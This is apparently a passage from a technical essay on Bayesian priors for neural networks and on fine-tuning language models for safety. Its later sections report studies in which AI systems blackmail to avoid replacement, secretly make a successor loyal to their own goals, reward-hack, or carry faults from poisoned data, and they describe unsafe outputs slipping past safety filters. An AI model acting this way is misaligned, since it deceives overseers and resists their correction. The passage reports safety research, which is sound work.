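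*Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same network architecture for the prior and the posterior. The divergence between the distributions over functions is then at most the divergence between the distributions over weights, which is finite. The method is meant for large networks, but the user again has to choose a distribution over weights, which a prior over functions was supposed to avoid.

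### When approximate inference loses the prior

A finite objective can still give the prior too little influence. Burt and colleagues tested this with linear regression, where the exact posterior is known. With 20 features and 40 noisy data points, every approximate function-space method fit the noise too closely. They had expected this because averaging the divergence over random sets of inputs gives a smaller value than the true divergence, which is the maximum over all sets. A second approximation, which estimates the divergence from samples, made the results much worse on two real datasets. Burt and colleagues left out a rescaling that the 2019 method uses to reduce overfitting, so their test may somewhat understate how well that method performs.

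They also warn that test scores can hide the problem, because a poor approximation sometimes predicts well. This would be serious for a safety prior, because an engineer could elicit a careful belief about rare situations, train the network, see good test results and never learn that the network did not reflect that belief.

Sampling from the posterior avoids these approximations but takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR10, Tran and colleagues collected 200 networks sampled 10,000 steps apart, or about two million steps in total.

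### Posteriors that work better cold

If the prior and likelihood are right, the posterior from Bayes' rule should give the best predictions on average. A 2020 study led by Florian Wenzel, which Tran and colleagues discuss, found that some deep networks predict better with a "cold" posterior, proportional to

p(w | D)^(1/T), with T below 1

At T = 0.5, this has the same effect as counting every training example twice and squaring the prior. The result suggests that the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

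Tran and colleagues attribute the benefit of cooling the posterior to a poor prior. On PreResNet20, cooling under the fixed Gaussian prior raised accuracy from 85.34% to 87.70%. Matching the Gaussian prior without cooling gave 86.86%, about two thirds of that gain, and the matched hierarchical prior reached 88.20%. On the small LeNet5, cooling reduced accuracy from 74.65% to 74.08%. They conclude that cooling helps only networks with many more weights than they need.

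A prior over functions does not always remove the effect. Sendera and colleagues reduced the weight of the prior term to 0.4 when training on the electricity readings, and the typical error fell from 0.0549 to 0.0537. This change is equivalent to counting each example 2.5 times. They suspect their Gaussian process did not suit the data, but the likelihood could also be the cause. For example, if people label images very carefully, a likelihood that allows for frequent mistakes gives each label too little weight, and counting each label twice would be a reasonable correction.

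Cooling can make a system less safe even when it improves accuracy. In the earlier example with a permitted and a forbidden function, the plant called a human after 18 examples, when the forbidden function's probability passed 5%. With T = 0.5, it would have called after 33. Tran and colleagues saw a similar effect in networks trained on digits, where the cold posterior tended to be overconfident on images of other characters.

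### Pixels that were always black

Averaging over the posterior can also do harm when inputs change. Suppose a network computes braking force from a camera image, and 100 pixels at the edge are black (value 0) in every training image. The weights on these pixels never affect the output during training, so afterward each still has its prior distribution, say a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The MAP estimate sets all these weights to zero.

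When sunlight raises these pixels to 1, the correct force stays at 2, and the MAP network still brakes with a force of 2. Each network drawn from the posterior adds 100 random weights to its total, and their sum has a standard deviation of 10. Since a braking force cannot be negative, totals below zero become zero. The average over all the networks is then 5.1, so the car brakes about two and a half times as hard as it should. The sampled networks' outputs vary widely, which would at least reveal the problem, and a rule based on that variation could hand control to the driver.

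A Gaussian process prior with a long length scale makes such a jump very improbable, but whether a matched weight prior does so depends on its form. If all the weights in a layer share one variance, matching on ordinary images may shrink the weights of the black pixels along with the rest. If each weight has its own distribution, matching doesn't restrict the black pixels' weights unless some of the images used have bright edges.

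Tran and colleagues got encouraging results on changed inputs. They tested PreResNet20 on CIFAR10 images with 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, and the matched hierarchical prior was more accurate than the average of five ordinary networks at every level. But these corruptions alter pixels that already vary in the training images, so they are a weak test of the problem with the black pixels.

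### One number for a language model

*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, October 2026) extends prior matching to RoBERTa-large, a language model with about 355 million weights, using it to set a prior for fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, U and V. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 16,384 numbers instead of about a million. If the entries of U and V have Gaussian priors with standard deviation σ, each entry of the product has variance θ = rσ⁴, where r is the rank (leaving aside a fixed scaling factor).

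For small changes, the prior covariance between the model's outputs at two inputs is approximately

θ × g(x)·g(x′)

where g(x) is the gradient, the list of how strongly each adapted weight affects the output at x. This expression works like the kernel of a Gaussian process centred on the pretrained model. The pretrained weights determine all of it except θ.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues estimate θ from the pretrained model's errors. Suppose its output is too low by 0.3 on one example and by 0.2 on another, and the product of the two examples' gradients is 20. The product of the errors is 0.06, so the estimate of θ from this pair is 0.06/20, or 0.003. A least-squares formula combines all pairs. The calculation takes at most 40 seconds, while fine-tuning takes 30 to 40 minutes.

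They tested the method on three sentiment datasets and one of news topics, with 64 to 4,096 training examples. Its probabilities for the correct labels were better than those of the MAP estimate in all 46 runs. Choosing the prior by trial and error on held-out examples still worked slightly better.

Approximate inference caused problems here too. In theory, the best value of 1/σ² should fall with the square root of the rank, but in the tests it fell in proportion to the rank itself. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues attribute this to a simplification in how they compute predictions. As a result, their prior became less suitable at high ranks.

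The estimate also assumes that fine-tuning changes the model only a little. In a small test network, the formulas were accurate as long as the prior variance of an output probability stayed below about 0.003, a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Teaching a model to refuse requests it used to answer would change its outputs far more.

Since θ comes from the fine-tuning labels, it does not represent anyone's prior belief. An expert could supply it instead by estimating how much fine-tuning should change a typical answer. But with a single number, the expert could not allow large changes on harmless questions while forbidding them on dangerous ones. According to Kuśmierczyk and colleagues, fitting a prior to an expert's judgements by this kind of search works only for simple, shallow models.

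Other recent work on pretrained models makes even less use of beliefs about functions. *BaLoRA* (2026) adapts large models with a weakly informative prior on the adapter's weights. *On-the-Fly Fine-Tuning of Foundational Neural Network Potentials* (2025) adapts models of the forces between atoms and calls the use of existing knowledge in the priors of Bayesian networks "very underutilized".

Scientific models may be easier to start with, because researchers often know something about the function in advance. A planned feature of the software library *laplax* (2025) would let users choose a Gaussian process prior for a network, such as one that favors repeating patterns. For molecular design, *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) trains one network to imitate random functions from a chosen process, freezes it and adds a second network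 that learns from data. A penalty on the second network's weights controls how far the result can depart from the prior. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues leave text generation, where a model makes a new prediction for every token, to future work.

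## Fine-tuning a language model as a Bayesian update

The earlier priors for neural networks were distributions over weights or the functions that weights produce. A language model also defines a distribution over responses. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one according to those probabilities. Engineers can treat this distribution as a prior and state rules about behaviour directly in terms of response probabilities, without translating them into statements about weights.

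Many engineers fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Training also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over responses. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that the model that maximizes expected reward minus this penalty is a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

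### The best model for a given reward

For one prompt, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability of response y, π(y) the fine-tuned model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence. A large β keeps the model close to the reference. Now multiply each reference probability by the exponential of the reward:

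π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the products over all responses, so the new probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. When this replaces r(y) in the objective, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π*(y))

The last sum is the KL divergence from π to π*, which is smallest when the two are equal, so π* is the best possible model.

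Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 1. The third response breaks a safety rule, but the reward model scores it highest.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, permitted | 0.60 | 1 | 1.63 | 0.41 |
| Second, permitted | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Third, forbidden | 0.10 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.51 |

The products add up to 3.94, so the optimal model has J = log 3.94, or 1.37. The unchanged reference model has J = 0.90. A model that always gave the third response would get a reward of 3, minus a penalty of log 10 for its distance from the reference, so its J would be 0.70.

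Without the KL term, always giving the third response would be optimal. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model, because the objective doesn't reward variety. Researchers have seen it produce repetitive and less fluent text.

### Reward as evidence

The factor exp(r(y)/β) acts as the likelihood. It can exceed 1, which the likelihood of a yes-or-no event cannot, but subtracting the same number from every reward leaves π* unchanged. Subtracting the largest reward, 3, gives rewards of −2, −3 and 0, and likelihoods of 0.14, 0.05 and 1. We can read these as the probabilities that a reviewer approves of each response. The optimal model's distribution is then the reference model's distribution conditioned on the reviewer's approval.

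Halving β has the same effect as two independent approvals. In the example, it raises the probability of the forbidden response from 0.51 to 0.89.

A penalty on a network's weights produces only the most probable network under the posterior, whereas the solution of the penalised problem here is the whole posterior. This helps safety less than it seems to, because the probabilities describe what the model will do. An inspector who gives a valve a 31% chance of being faulty can replace it, but a language model that gives a forbidden response a probability of 0.31 will send it to about 31 users in every 100.

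Training only approximates π*, because a network may be unable to represent it exactly. Korbak and colleagues value the Bayesian view partly because it separates the mistake of choosing the wrong target distribution from that of approximating the right one badly. They concede that it does not explain some regularities in training and gives little guidance on settings such as β. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) extends the view to other training methods and shows that reinforcement learning with a KL term is a special case of training a model towards a chosen distribution.

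### Three ways to write one rule

The engineer could leave the rule out, subtract 4 from the reward of any forbidden response, or condition the model on obeying the rule.

| Encoding | First response | Second response | Forbidden response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Penalty of 4 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.019 |
| Conditioning on obedience | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 |

The penalty divides the odds of the forbidden response by e⁴, or about 55. As with weight decay, the effect depends on another setting, here β. With β = 10, the same penalty divides the odds by only 1.5 and leaves the forbidden response with a probability of 0.086.

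Conditioning multiplies each probability by b(y), which is 1 if the response obeys the rule and 0 if it does not. (Korbak and colleagues accidentally print this definition the wrong way round.) *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) derives this form as the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model among those that never break the rule. Without rewards, the permitted responses in the example would have probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, so the first would remain twice as probable as the second.

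The engineer can use rejection sampling here, as with the small networks, but it is slow on any prompt where the reference model nearly always breaks the rule. Khalifa and colleagues instead train a network to imitate the conditioned distribution. This avoids the repeated attempts, but the trained network can still break the rule.

Conditioning is a hard constraint, so it suits orders better than beliefs that evidence may need to correct.

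### When the safety check makes mistakes

For a model with millions of users, the checker that identifies forbidden responses is usually another learned model. Let the third response in the example stand for a large group of forbidden responses with the same reward, and suppose the checker misses 10% of them. Conditioning on passing the check then leaves the group with a probability of 0.094 instead of zero. A penalty of log 10, or 2.3, would give exactly the same result, so an imperfect check turns a hard constraint into a soft one.

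The risk depends on the reward and β as well as the miss rate. Only 1.1% of the reference model's responses that pass the check are forbidden. The reward raises that share because the forbidden responses score highest, and the share rises further as β falls.

| Use of the reward | Forbidden share of the model's responses |
|---|---|
| Reward ignored | 0.011 |
| β = 1 | 0.094 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.46 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.98 |

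*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses the same problem in best-of-N sampling, a common method that does not retrain the model. The model writes N responses, a safety model removes those it classifies as unsafe, and the system returns the remaining response with the highest reward. The paper distinguishes contamination, the unsafe responses that pass the check, from amplification, the tendency of the reward to favour them.

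They proved that if most of the highest-scoring responses that pass the check are unsafe, the probability of returning an unsafe response approaches 1 as N grows, even if such responses are rare and both models are accurate on average. For example, if 1% of responses are unsafe, pass the check and outscore every safe response, the system returns an unsafe one 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500.

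In a test on 714 adversarial prompts, a separate classifier judged 9.1% of returned responses unsafe with one candidate and 13.4% with 256. The share fell to 6.8% when Wachi and colleagues replaced only the reward model. Testing the safety model alone would not have revealed this difference.

Amplification is limited if the final choice stays close to the distribution of responses that passed the check. Wachi and colleagues derived a bound for this case that does not grow with N. The bound still depends on the contamination, which only a better check can reduce. With the second reward model, their cautious method did slightly worse than ordinary best-of-N (8.7% against 6.8%), because that reward model already tended to give safe responses higher scores.

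### Finding the penalty from a budget

Constrained training starts from a limit on violations instead of a penalty, as does the method of Huang, Pang and colleagues for small networks. The engineer sets the limit, for example that at most 1% of responses may break the rule, and an algorithm finds the penalty, called a multiplier and written λ.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show how to do this without retraining the model. A cost model measures how harmful each response is, and the optimal model is the reference model reweighted by exp((reward − λ × cost)/β). They prove that the average cost never rises as λ increases, so a binary search can find the right value. If the forbidden response has a cost of 1 and the others have none, the search in the example might go as follows:

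| Multiplier tried | Probability of the forbidden response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | lower it |
| 2.5 | 0.079 | raise it |
| 3.75 | 0.024 | raise it |
| 4.38 | 0.013 | raise it |
| 4.69 | 0.009 | lower it |

The multiplier settles at 4.63. It would be 3.0 with a budget of 5% and 6.9 with a budget of 0.1%. Chittepu and colleagues call it a shadow price because it is the amount of reward needed to offset one unit of harm in a response. They estimate it from sampled responses to a small set of prompts and use it in methods such as best-of-N. The multiplier is only a rule of thumb for methods that steer the model one token at a time, because the calculation applies to complete responses.

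Khalifa and colleagues had already solved for such a multiplier to control how often a feature appears in a model's texts. In one of their examples, all the texts must be about sports, and half must mention a female character. Judging texts one at a time can't enforce the second requirement, because a text that mentions only men breaks no rule.

When engineers do retrain the model, they usually adjust the multiplier during training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard procedure, which alternates between improving the model under the current multipliers and adjusting each multiplier according to how far the model is over or under the corresponding budget.

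### A budget needs a calibrated measurement

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, tested this procedure on a model that answers requests containing text and images. One budget allowed harmful help in 10% of responses to harmful requests, and the other allowed refusals of 10% of harmless requests. After each training step, the software changed each multiplier by

0.5 × (measured rate − budget)

and kept it between 0 and 10. An open language model measured the rates by estimating the probability that each response was harmful or was a refusal.

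This scorer ranked responses well but overestimated the probability of refusal. On labelled responses to harmless requests, it reported an average refusal probability of 0.18 when the true rate was 0.02. The multiplier therefore kept rising to correct excess refusals that did not exist, which pushed the model away from refusing. Han proved that if the multiplier settles between its limits, the true rate equals the budget minus the scorer's bias. Here that would be 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, which no model can reach.

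Han corrected the bias by collecting labels for some training responses and fitting a curve from the scorer's probabilities to the true rates. About 200 labels per question were enough to reduce the bias to roughly 0.01. On 1,037 adversarial requests, the model gave harmful help in 8.9% of cases after ordinary training, 7.6% with the uncorrected budgets and 4.8% with the corrected ones. However, refusals rose from 1.3% to 4.0% on 100 harmless requests that looked risky. On a larger set of 400 harmless queries, Han reports a refusal rate of at most 2%.

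Another experiment changed a scorer's probabilities without changing their order. Raising every probability to the power 0.3, which turns 0.1 into 0.5, drove both multipliers to their maximum of 10. Cubing every probability, which turns 0.1 into 0.001, made the model look safe enough from the start, so the multipliers fell to zero and the model was no safer than without a budget. Developers usually judge scorers by how well they rank responses, which was the same in all these runs.

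A common training method also cancelled the multiplier. It standardises the rewards of several responses to the same prompt by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. Suppose two responses have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 − (1 + λ) × harm, where λ is the multiplier. With λ = 0, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.4, which standardise to +1 and −1. With λ = 9, they are −1 and −5, which also standardise to +1 and −1. In Han's runs with this method, the harm multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but harmful help did not fall. Han had to change the standardisation before any budget could work.

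Training may not meet even a well-measured budget. With another scorer, a harm budget of 5% left harmful help at 6.5% on new requests, and the multiplier was still rising when training stopped after 80 steps. The multiplier from a finished run is also not a reliable fixed penalty for the next run. In a run with a 10% budget, the multiplier peaked at 2.0 and ended at 1.42, and harmful help was 7.6%. Training with a fixed penalty of 2 gave 8.1%, but a fixed penalty of 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as no penalty.

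### Average budgets and single requests

A model can meet a limit on its average rate of forbidden responses and still give them often on a few prompts. Suppose it gives a forbidden response 0.1% of the time on 99 prompts and 90% of the time on one. The average over the 100 prompts is just under 1%, so the model meets a 1% limit, but anyone who finds that one prompt can get a forbidden response about nine times out of ten.

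*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) puts a separate constraint on each training example. In its safety test, the model had to assign a refusal at least a set probability for each harmful request and at most a set probability for each harmless one. Each example has its own multiplier, which rises while the model violates that example's constraint, so training concentrates on the difficult examples.

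They compared this with a fixed penalty and with a constraint on the average. The table shows the average constraint value over the worst 5% of test examples, in units that differ between rows.

| Task | Fixed penalty | Constraint on the average | Constraint on every example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Deciding when to use a software tool | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
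| Ranking search results | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |

In the ranking task, Hounie and colleagues also tried larger penalties and tighter limits on the average. Both mainly reduced moderate violations and left the largest ones in place. Under the formula for the optimal model, a higher multiplier would lower the average cost on every prompt, including those with the largest violations. But the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them and can reduce its average violation by improving on the easy ones.

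With constraints on every example, the model refused all the harmful requests held back from training, and a measure of its general helpfulness fell by 5%. The other methods lowered helpfulness by 9% to reach the same refusal rate. The result did not fully carry over to a second set of harmful requests, where a classifier judged 96% of the model's responses harmless. Hounie and colleagues say their method also did better on the main training objective in all three tasks. For tool use, however, the average constraint scored slightly better (7.0 against 7.5, where lower is better), though the difference was well within the variation between runs.

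Some constraints may be impossible to satisfy together, for example if someone has labelled a harmless request as harmful. Hounie and colleagues therefore let the software loosen individual constraints, with a penalty for doing so. With two smaller penalties, the share of harmless responses on the second dataset fell from 96% to 77% and 60%, while the model stayed closer to its helpful reference. The software loosens a constraint when satisfying it would worsen the model too much in other respects. The constraint could concern a mislabelled request, or equally a dangerous one that is hard for the model to recognise, so I would have someone read the examples with the most loosened constraints before release.

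New requests have no multipliers of their own, so whether the constraints hold for these requests depends on how well the network generalises. Hounie and colleagues report test results on this but no proof.

### Setting a filter to control a stated risk

Engineers can calibrate the filter instead of changing the model. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, use the language model as the prior and condition on the response scoring at least τ. They choose τ from labelled responses so that the expected loss stays below a limit α set by the user. They applied the method to false claims, but the loss could also record whether a response is dangerous.

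To score a response, another language model rates its confidence in each claim, and the software multiplies the ratings. Five claims rated 0.9 give a score of 0.59. The threshold τ could be set to 1 − α if the ratings were perfectly calibrated. Because they are not, the software tries different thresholds on prompts for which it has several labelled responses.

Some prompts may have no response that passes. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore add an explicit refusal to answer, which always passes and counts as correct, and give it 10% of the prior probability. Suppose that the model has written 20 responses to a prompt, so that each has a prior probability of 0.045. If six pass and two of those contain a false claim, the probability of a false answer is

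(2 × 0.045) / (0.10 + 6 × 0.045) = 0.24

and the probability of declining to answer is 0.27. The software averages the first number over all calibration prompts, with small corrections that make the result cautious, and picks the lowest threshold that keeps the average below α.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence ratings are poor, because poor ratings lead to a stricter threshold and more refusals. It requires correct labels and new prompts of the same kind as the calibration prompts. For a finite number of responses, it applies to a system that draws 20 responses to each new prompt and chooses among them in the same way. It covers only the average over prompts, so, like an average budget, it doesn't limit the risk on any single prompt.

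Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on biographies of 682 people and on 500 mathematics problems, and the error rates stayed within the chosen limits. They compared it with an earlier method that deletes doubtful claims from a finished response. Deleting steps from a mathematical solution often left it incomplete, while the new method either kept the whole solution or declined to answer. On biographies, a language model used as a judge preferred the earlier method's shortened answers overall, because it gave refusals low ratings.

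Because declining counts as correct, the limit only loosely constrains how many of the answers users receive are false. A system that declined 60% of all questions and made false claims in response to another 10% would satisfy a limit of 10%, but a quarter of its answers would be false.

The method also needs many labelled prompts to certify very small risks. One of its corrections adds 1/(n + 1) to the average loss, where n is the number of calibration prompts. With the 632 biographies used for calibration, no threshold could satisfy a limit below 0.16%. A limit of one in a million would require about a million labelled prompts.

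### Which numbers an expert could supply

| Method | Number that sets the strictness | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Penalty relative to β | Judgements about pairs of responses |
| Conditioning on a checked rule | The checker's miss rate | Labelled responses, or an expert if there are none |
| Budget on the average | Tolerated rate of violations | A policy decision |
| Constraint on every example | Required probability of refusal | A policy decision for each kind of request |
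| Conformal posterior sampling | Tolerated share of bad responses | A policy decision |

An expert could set the penalty indirectly, by estimating what share of well-informed reviewers should prefer the permitted response. Reward models usually assume that the log odds of a person preferring one response to another equal the difference between their rewards. In the example, the forbidden response has a reward 2 higher than the first response, which is permitted, so 88% of people would prefer the forbidden one. With a penalty of 4, 88% would prefer the permitted one. If the expert thinks the share should be 99%, the penalty has to be 6.6. But this estimate applies only to one pair of responses. A forbidden response with a reward of 10 would still beat the permitted one after a penalty of 6.6.

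The tolerated rates are easier to state, but they are decisions about acceptable harm. A safety officer can choose 1% without knowing anything about the model. Past events cannot show that the choice was wrong, so calibration questions are of no use here.

None of these methods gets the prior from an expert either. The reference model learned its probabilities from text, and developers can change them by changing that text. In the example, lowering the forbidden response's reference probability from 0.10 to 0.001 would reduce its odds about as much as a penalty of 4.7.

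Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, set constraints using examples of text labelled safe or unsafe instead of stated numbers. From these examples, their software learns boundaries and thresholds in the model's internal values. When the model is about to leave the safe region, the software shifts those values back. People decide only which examples are unsafe, and the labels and training settings determine how strict the constraints are.

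An engineer's assumed miss rate for a safety check can be wrong, and labelled responses are the best way to measure the true rate. As with the experts' 1% forecasts, it takes about 300 examples without a miss to show that a checker misses fewer than 1% of some kind of forbidden response. No such examples exist for a kind of harm that nobody has yet seen a model produce, so an expert's estimate may be all the engineer has. If the expert in the three-response example said 1% but the true miss rate was 10%, the engineer would expect the forbidden response 1% of the time and get it 9.4% of the time.

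## Changing a language model's starting tendencies through its training text

When engineers fine-tune with a KL penalty, the reference model is a prior in the mathematical sense. AI researchers also use the word more loosely, for what a language model tends to do before fine-tuning or in situations that fine-tuning did not cover. The model acquires these tendencies in pretraining, when it learns to predict a huge collection of text, including many stories and research papers in which an AI deceives people or resists shutdown. A model that learns to continue such texts may give the same behaviour a high probability when it acts as an AI assistant.

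Some researchers therefore add documents to the training text in which AI systems behave well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) try to change what they call the "alignment prior". They define it as the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model (one without fine-tuning) draws from when it acts as a particular persona.

### Fifteen million documents about AI

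Tice and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal for an AI, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

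Several language models then wrote about 5,600 documents for each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts. In half of the documents, an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and in the rest it takes the misaligned one. The documents are written as news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts or film summaries, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative. The models wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, so these test whether the effect carries over to other questions.

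The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on text from which a word filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the text. They trained each of the other two on ordinary text plus one kind of synthetic document, which made up about 1% of the total. They then fine-tuned all four on the same data, which included 150,000 conversations about safety. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt.

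| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 13% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the ordinary model and the one with aligned examples from 36 points to 22. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. Adding the good examples also lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 0.49 to 0.45.

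These questions are an easy test because the models only pick between two written options and never act. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

### Fine-tuning did not behave like Bayes' rule

A Bayesian update on the same evidence would multiply each model's odds of giving the misaligned answer to a given question by the same factor. With fine-tuning, the ordinary model's odds fell from 0.81 to 0.54, while those of the model with aligned examples rose from 0.10 to 0.15. The model with misaligned examples started with the highest odds and ended with lower odds than the ordinary model, which Bayes' rule does not allow on any single question if the evidence is the same. These figures are averages over thousands of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the idea that the documents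 set a prior that fine-tuning then updates.

Tice and colleagues suggest that the model with aligned examples got slightly worse because the safety conversations were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, not deception or seeking power. They also suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. When they added the misaligned documents only at the end of pretraining, the model still chose badly 46% of the time after fine-tuning.

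A post about the same study, also titled *Alignment Pretraining*, describes another departure from Bayes' rule. After further fine-tuning on harmless material, the models drifted back towards the rates they had before any fine-tuning. In a Bayesian update, data with no bearing on a question leaves the odds unchanged.

### Later results at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 aligned documents and another on as many misaligned ones, then trained both to reason about mathematics and code. On the questions of Tice and colleagues, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. They scored about the same on most tests with realistic conversations, and when they worked as agents, neither differed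 significantly from a copy without extra documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on misaligned documents did better.

Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) believe that a model falls back on its "pretraining prior" in situations that its safety training did not cover. One sign of this was that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a test scenario when the AI in it was not named Claude. They trained a model on stories about admirable AI characters and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave. In a scenario where an AI could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used such techniques in every production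 model since Claude Opus 4.5.

The two results may be compatible. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. But the studies also used different documents and models, either of which could explain the difference. Stories helped at Anthropic, for example, while Tice and colleagues got poor results from rewriting old novels to include a kind AI companion.

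Researchers also disagree about when to add the documents. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of aligned documents at the end of pretraining and got a misaligned rate of 15% after fine-tuning, close to the 13% they got by spreading eleven times as many tokens throughout pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person comments, based on a constitution, into about 10% of ordinary documents. Starting late was enough to make their models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers. But only models trained on the comments from the beginning made safer choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas, and this advantage over a late start grew from about 4 points to 19 when the researchers used a larger model and more text. A late start may have looked sufficient in Tice and colleagues' study because the documents they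 added late closely resembled their test questions.

Documents have so far done little to prevent misalignment that spreads from bad training. Some models that learn reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but they did not prevent this spread in a model with 70 billion weights. Tice and colleagues also failed to prevent a similar spread with their aligned documents.

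### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

The largest published stress test shows that later data can easily overturn the effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with 110 billion weights on 190 million tokens about a charter that sets out which crew should get each voyage, regardless of price. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

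Changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, so that the cheapest crew won in violation of the charter reduced this to 13%. But when Baines and colleagues asked the model about the charter, it described and endorsed the rules about as often as before, so an engineer who relied on such conversations would have missed the change.

An ideal Bayesian could have reached the same conclusion, so this result is not necessarily a sign of fragility. All 164 examples that distinguished between the two motives favoured low cost, and the other 8,028 fit both equally well, so they were no evidence for either. In the earlier two-function example, 49 weak examples were enough to overcome a prior of 0.01. But a charter is an order, so a few examples that violate it should not override it.

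The documents also worked poorly for rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on documents about the charter. The improvement was smaller when the documents only described the two clauses, without showing an AI applying them.

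### Writing documents without stating a probability

An expert on AI safety could write such documents, or write a text like Claude's constitution for language models to base them on. This is easier than giving opinions about weights, and it lets the expert include reasons, which is impossible with three percentiles. But in these studies nobody stated in advance how probable a misaligned action should be. Tice and colleagues chose to make the documents 1% of the text and then measured a misaligned rate of 9%. The same 500 million tokens gave a rate of 6% when added during the last tenth of pretraining and 0.9% when added after pretraining.

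Developers could make the procedure more like predictive elicitation. The expert would first state a tolerable rate for each kind of situation, and the developers would then adjust the number and timing of the documents until the base model's measured rates matched. Each full training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, so repeated adjustment would be practical only if the documents were added late in training.

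Even a perfect match would leave the strength of the prior unknown. The two braking priors made the same predictions, but a single test changed them by very different amounts. Similarly, it might take few or many opposing examples to reverse a 90% rate of following the charter. Baines and colleagues had to add such examples to find the number, which was different for the opposite motive. In a model trained on documents about minimising cost, 164 examples favouring the charter reduced the rate of choosing the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%, a smaller change than in the other direction.

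Reading the documents carefully would not settle the matter either. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists several studies in which harmless or unrelated training data made models broadly misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and create a hidden fault in another.

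### A proposal to state ethical priors as numbers

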